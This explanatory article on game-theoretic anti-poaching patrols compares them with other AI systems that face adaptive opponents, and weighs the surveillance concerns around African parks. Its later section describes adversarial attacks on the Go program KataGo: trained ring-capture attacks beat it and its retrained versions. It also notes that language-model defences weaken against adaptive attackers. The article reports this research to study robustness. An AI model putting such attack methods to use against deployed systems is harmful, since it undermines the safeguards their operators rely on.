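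Similar complaints come from villages beside South Africa's Kruger National Park. In research by the geographer Mbuelo Laura Mashau, 88.7% of residents in one village and 98.7% in another reported armed raids on homes. A spokesperson for Kruger told Pulitzer Center that the national parks agency was not aware of the allegations and had no jurisdiction outside the park. The accounts are serious and consistent, but they do not show how much the technology contributed. It is unclear from Oyaka's story, for example, whether a drone, an alert or a passing patrol led the rangers to him.

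Rosaleen Duffy, a professor of international politics, warns that conservation groups collect huge amounts of data without the training to keep it safe, and that armies and police may want all of it. The concern is a practical one in Uganda, where soldiers work in the parks alongside rangers. The Authority's spokesperson, Bashir Hangi, replies that rangers fly drones only over protected areas and do not spy on villages. Annet Tuheisomwe, head of the Authority's prosecution unit, says that staff keep anything the devices record outside a park confidential, and that only criminals need to worry. Margaret Kasumba, its head of law enforcement, concedes that the Authority has not done enough to explain the technology to residents.

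The Authority's strongest argument is its results in court. Uganda's wildlife court has dealt with more than 2,500 cases since 2017 and recorded at least 600 convictions. Tuheisomwe puts the success rate above 80% in cases that rely on EarthRanger data. At a February 2026 hearing, a ranger from Murchison Falls used EarthRanger coordinates to place five men where someone had killed a young elephant. That case was still open in April.

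The 80% conviction rate is hard to interpret without the number of cases or the rate for similar cases that lacked tracking data. Prosecutors may use the data mainly when rangers caught someone in the park, and those cases would be strong anyway. Convictions also do not show whether poaching fell.

They also don't show who goes to prison. Moses Olinga of the International Fund for Animal Welfare told Pulitzer Center that leading traffickers often plead guilty and pay a fine, while a villager with a piece of bushmeat can in theory get several years in prison. The patrol game doesn't distinguish between such people either. In the valleys, the rangers' loss is whatever the hunter gains, so a plan that deprives a poor family of meat scores as well as one that deprives a syndicate of profit. Emogor intends to use the hunters' GPS records to estimate how much food and income their households would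 lose if patrols improved, and to give policymakers the figures. A planner could subtract that loss from a patrol's value, though someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

Harsh enforcement also creates a practical problem. Okello says that many residents are threatening to block roads and stop selling food to anyone who works for the Authority. Rangers would ask these same residents for information.

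### Adding informants to the game

*Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) extends the patrol game to include villagers who tip off rangers. The site manager supplies a list of possible poachers, and the rangers have a list of villagers they know are not poachers. Each villager has some probability of reporting an attack by each poacher. The rangers choose which villagers to recruit, up to a fixed number, then receive tips and decide which places to protect.

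If two recruits would report a poacher's trip with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7. If this poacher goes out on half of all days, silence from both lowers the chance that he is out today from 50% to 23%. When a tip arrives, the rangers protect the places where they gain most, counting both the poachers in the tips and those who are probably there but unreported. On other days they follow their routine mixed strategy.

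In the model's example with three valleys, an informant who passes on half of the hunter's plans would cut the hunter's expected payoff from 3.75 to about 1.9, if the team always responds in time. A second patrol team would cut it to 1.3, but would cost far more than one informant in most parks. With many hunters and one team, the informant is less useful because the team can follow only one tip at a time.

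Choosing whom to recruit is a hard computing problem, partly because recruits can be more useful together than separately. In one of the paper's examples, recruiting either of two villagers alone leaves the rangers' expected score at 3, but recruiting both raises it to 3.375, so a manager who tested them one at a time would recruit neither.

The model also allows hunters to adapt. At first they know only the routine patrols. As rangers act on tips, hunters notice that patrols have increased in some places and move, which changes the tips and therefore the patrols. This cycle may never settle. In an example with two targets, hunters with a rationality parameter λ of 2.9 end up making 43% of their attacks on the first target. At λ = 3.0, that share swings endlessly between 29% and 57%. No ranger could estimate λ that precisely, so a manager could not predict which pattern would occur.

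Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on randomly generated games, many with only six targets. The rangers did slightly worse against a poacher who knew about the informants than against one who didn't. In the model, most poachers don't know about the informants unless someone inside the ranger force tells them.

It also assumes that every tip is correct. The paper leaves dishonest informants to future work and suggests paying them in ways that reward the truth. This assumption could be the first to fail around Murchison Falls. A villager with a grudge could name a neighbour, who might then face the kind of arrest Oyaka describes. Informants are also at risk if hunters work out who talked, but the model includes only the cost of recruiting them.

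The lists raise the surveillance problem again. Huang and colleagues suggest that the links between villagers and poachers could come from a local social media application or from managers' past records. A park that did this would map who knows whom in the villages around it, including people nobody suspects of anything.

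## How other AI systems have fared against opponents who adapt

Poachers can change their habits for months before a park notices, so patrol records are little help in judging how well a learned plan works once poachers have adjusted to it. Other defenders get better feedback, since ticket inspectors find out on the spot who hasn't paid, and the owner of a game-playing program knows after every game whether it lost.

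### Fare dodgers, airports and harbours

Milind Tambe's group also designed patrols for the Los Angeles Metro. On 21 weekdays in July and August 2013, two sheriff's officers checked tickets for up to two hours a day on the Blue line, which has 22 stations. They followed a schedule from a Stackelberg game on 11 days and a uniformly random one on the other 10, without being told which was which. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) gives the averages per half hour, counting warnings, citations and arrests as captures.

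| Schedule | Passengers checked | Captures | Captures per passenger checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 96.77 | 15.52 | 16.0% |
| Random | 60.85 | 9.55 | 15.7% |

The game schedule produced 63% more captures than the random schedule, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of the gain came from checking more people, because the game schedule sent officers to crowded trains and stations, which a simple rule could also do. The researchers had no time to test a fixed deployment at the busiest places, which they expected to fail only in the long run, once riders had learned where the officers stood. The random schedule was a fairly strong baseline, though, because officers could ask for a new schedule if a location looked unpromising. They did so eight times under the random schedule and never under the game schedule.

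Riders had little chance to adapt. The two schedules ran on alternate days at the same hours, and officers patrolled the line for only 27 hours in total. Any rider who learned something would have reacted to a blend of the two schedules, so the change would have appeared in both rows of the table. Delle Fave and colleagues concede that riders could not have learned the mix in that time. They suggest a year-long experiment to measure how riders respond, but *AI for Social Impact* still relied on the 21-day test in 2020.

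The simulated riders in the same study do adapt, skipping the $1.50 ticket whenever the expected fine is lower. Late trains and medical emergencies had kept interrupting officers in earlier trials, so the researchers varied the chance of an interruption. When it rose from zero to 5%, evasion rose from about 11% to 44% under one fixed schedule and 74% under another. Evasion barely changed under a schedule that officers could update on a phone. The increases are so steep because simulated riders on the same trip all know the exact odds and start evading at the same point. Real riders would probably change more gradually.

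The Metro hosted two shorter tests, which Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) describe in *Security Games in the Field*. In an eight-hour counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers, observers rated the game schedule above a human-made one on 11 of 12 statements about security. The exercise had no attackers, and the officers used the game schedule second, after some practice. In the other test, four officers patrolled against crime for two hours on each of two days. They wrote five citations and made two arrests, but there was no other schedule for comparison. These tests were still better than most, since *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the Metro system as the only one of the deployed security games "truly evaluated in the field".

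Police at Los Angeles airport began randomising their vehicle checkpoints in August 2007 with a program called ARMOR. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reported three firearms found in the first few months. In January 2009 alone, seven stops turned up firearms, including one with 22 weapons. Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, call the January figures encouraging but not conclusive. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. They then got a larger budget and ran several, so they would probably have found more weapons even without randomising. The researchers could not see the arrest statistics, which the airport treats as sensitive, and nobody knows how many weapons got through.

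In Boston, the Coast Guard has used a similar program to schedule harbour patrols since April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that patrols used to peak on the fifth day of the week and drop on the second, and that this pattern disappeared under the program. A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved, and crews began to report illicit activity where they had documented none before. But the team had also given the crews new guidance on how to patrol, and nobody observed how real attackers responded.

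The comparison of weekly patterns is worth copying because a defender can make it without seeing an opponent. A park manager could count past patrols by weekday, hour and valley to see what a poacher who recorded them would have learned.

### Go programs and the attackers trained to beat them

The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go, where attackers could try as often as they liked. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is much better than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker could see how the copy would reply to any position, but it could not see the copy's weights.

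*Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo without playing Go well. The program leads KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Beginners can learn to defend against this, but KataGo failed to detect the threat. The paper also reports that human experts have won with the same method and that it works against other top programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

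From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The retrained program defended well against the original attacker. Researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained versions. The table gives the results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) and *Beyond the Board* (2024), a shorter account of the same work. Search is roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

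| KataGo version | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |

These rates show that retraining made KataGo harder to beat but still left it open to an attacker trained against the latest version. They don't form a trend, because the attackers were trained differently and KataGo's search varied. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and lets a dead group of stones come back to life. Training that attacker took 6% as much computing as training the network it beat.

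Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they retrained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. In each round, KataGo soon beat the attacker it had just been retrained against in more than 95% of games. They then trained a new attacker that had not played the intermediate versions, with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 81% of games against the final version when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move. The new attacker also used a ring, but with a different arrangement of stones. Humans find the variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one did not carry over to the next.

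Changing the type of neural network did not solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a transformer, the design behind language models, and ring attacks still beat it. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In their network, which mixes transformer layers with the older kind, the attack's estimated chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. They tested it on 24 recorded games by the 2022 attacker and did not train a new attacker against it. Resisting old attacks is weak evidence of safety, since the researchers who built the attackers found that "defending against any fixed static attack was quick and easy".

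When Tseng and colleagues published their study at the AAAI conference in 2025, they still concluded that none of their defences withstood adaptive attacks. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but there seems to be no published case of a Go program holding out against an attacker newly trained to beat it. Similarly, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that language model defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks did much worse against attackers who adapted.

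### What makes a learned plan easy to exploit

Attackers beat Go-playing AI systems because they could make many attempts, see each result and practise on a copy of the system. The longer a defender takes to notice a failure, the longer an opponent can exploit it. Poachers differ from Go attackers on most of these points, and snare hunters also differ from rhino syndicates.

| Opponent | When he learns the result | What a failed attempt costs | Copy to practise on | When the defender sees a success |
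|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go attacker | After each game | Computing time | Yes | After each game |
| Fare dodger | During the trip | A warning or fine | No | Only if an officer checks him |
| Snare hunter | At his next visit | A little wire and the catch | No | Months later, if ever |
| Rhino syndicate | During the raid | Possible arrest or death | No | Often within hours |

A snare hunter learns about patrols slowly and from ambiguous evidence. Suppose rangers visit a valley once a month and find a fifth of the snares. A hunter who keeps ten snares there loses two a month to the rangers, and perhaps one more to rot or animals. After two months he has lost four to the rangers, hardly enough to show him that the patrols have changed.

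A hunter with sixty snares can put five of them in a new valley for a month and risk only a twelfth of that month's catch, so he can experiment almost as freely as a Go program. A poaching syndicate has less freedom, because testing a new way into a reserve risks a gunfight.

A poacher would need a park's model and patrol records to rehearse against its patrol planner, and no poacher is known to have them. An informant's tip about today's patrol may be more useful to him than a copy of the planner, but it is out of date by the next day.

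Failures are harder to notice in poaching patrols than in fare inspection. If fare dodging on the Blue line doubled, officers who checked the same number of people would catch about 31 dodgers every half hour instead of 16, and would probably notice within a day. At Srepok, where rangers make about 13 finds each dry season, a manager would need most of the season to be reasonably sure that a doubling was not chance. Rangers would record no rise at all in places they no longer visit.

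### Whether slow feedback flatters patrols

The field trials of PAWS were too short for hunters to learn much, so the model could do well even if hunters would easily evade its patrols once they understood them. The results may therefore partly reflect how long hunters take to notice the patrol pattern. The Go program KataGo also looked safe while it faced only the old attack.

Patrols are probably less fragile than the Go programs. Hunters learn slowly, and that doesn't change when a trial ends. A park that revises its plan every season could stay ahead of hunters who need a year to understand the last one. Hunters also can't practice thousands of times against a fixed plan. And the model's ranking still held in Srepok's second trial.

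A good patrol mix also guarantees a limit on what a hunter can gain by learning it, as the five-in-eight schedule does in the two valleys. Delle Fave and colleagues relied on the same kind of guarantee in Los Angeles, because it holds whether or not riders have watched the officers. KataGo had no such guarantee, and an attacker who found its flaw won the whole game. But the guarantee protects a park only if it randomises its patrols, which the PAWS route planner doesn't always do, and has a fair idea of what each place is worth to hunters.

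A sudden collapse like KataGo's is unlikely, because hunters have no way to search for a trick that beats the plan nine times in ten. A slow decline is much harder to rule out. If hunters take a year to move away from the patrols and the manager takes another year to find out, a successful two-month trial at the start would not have revealed the problem.
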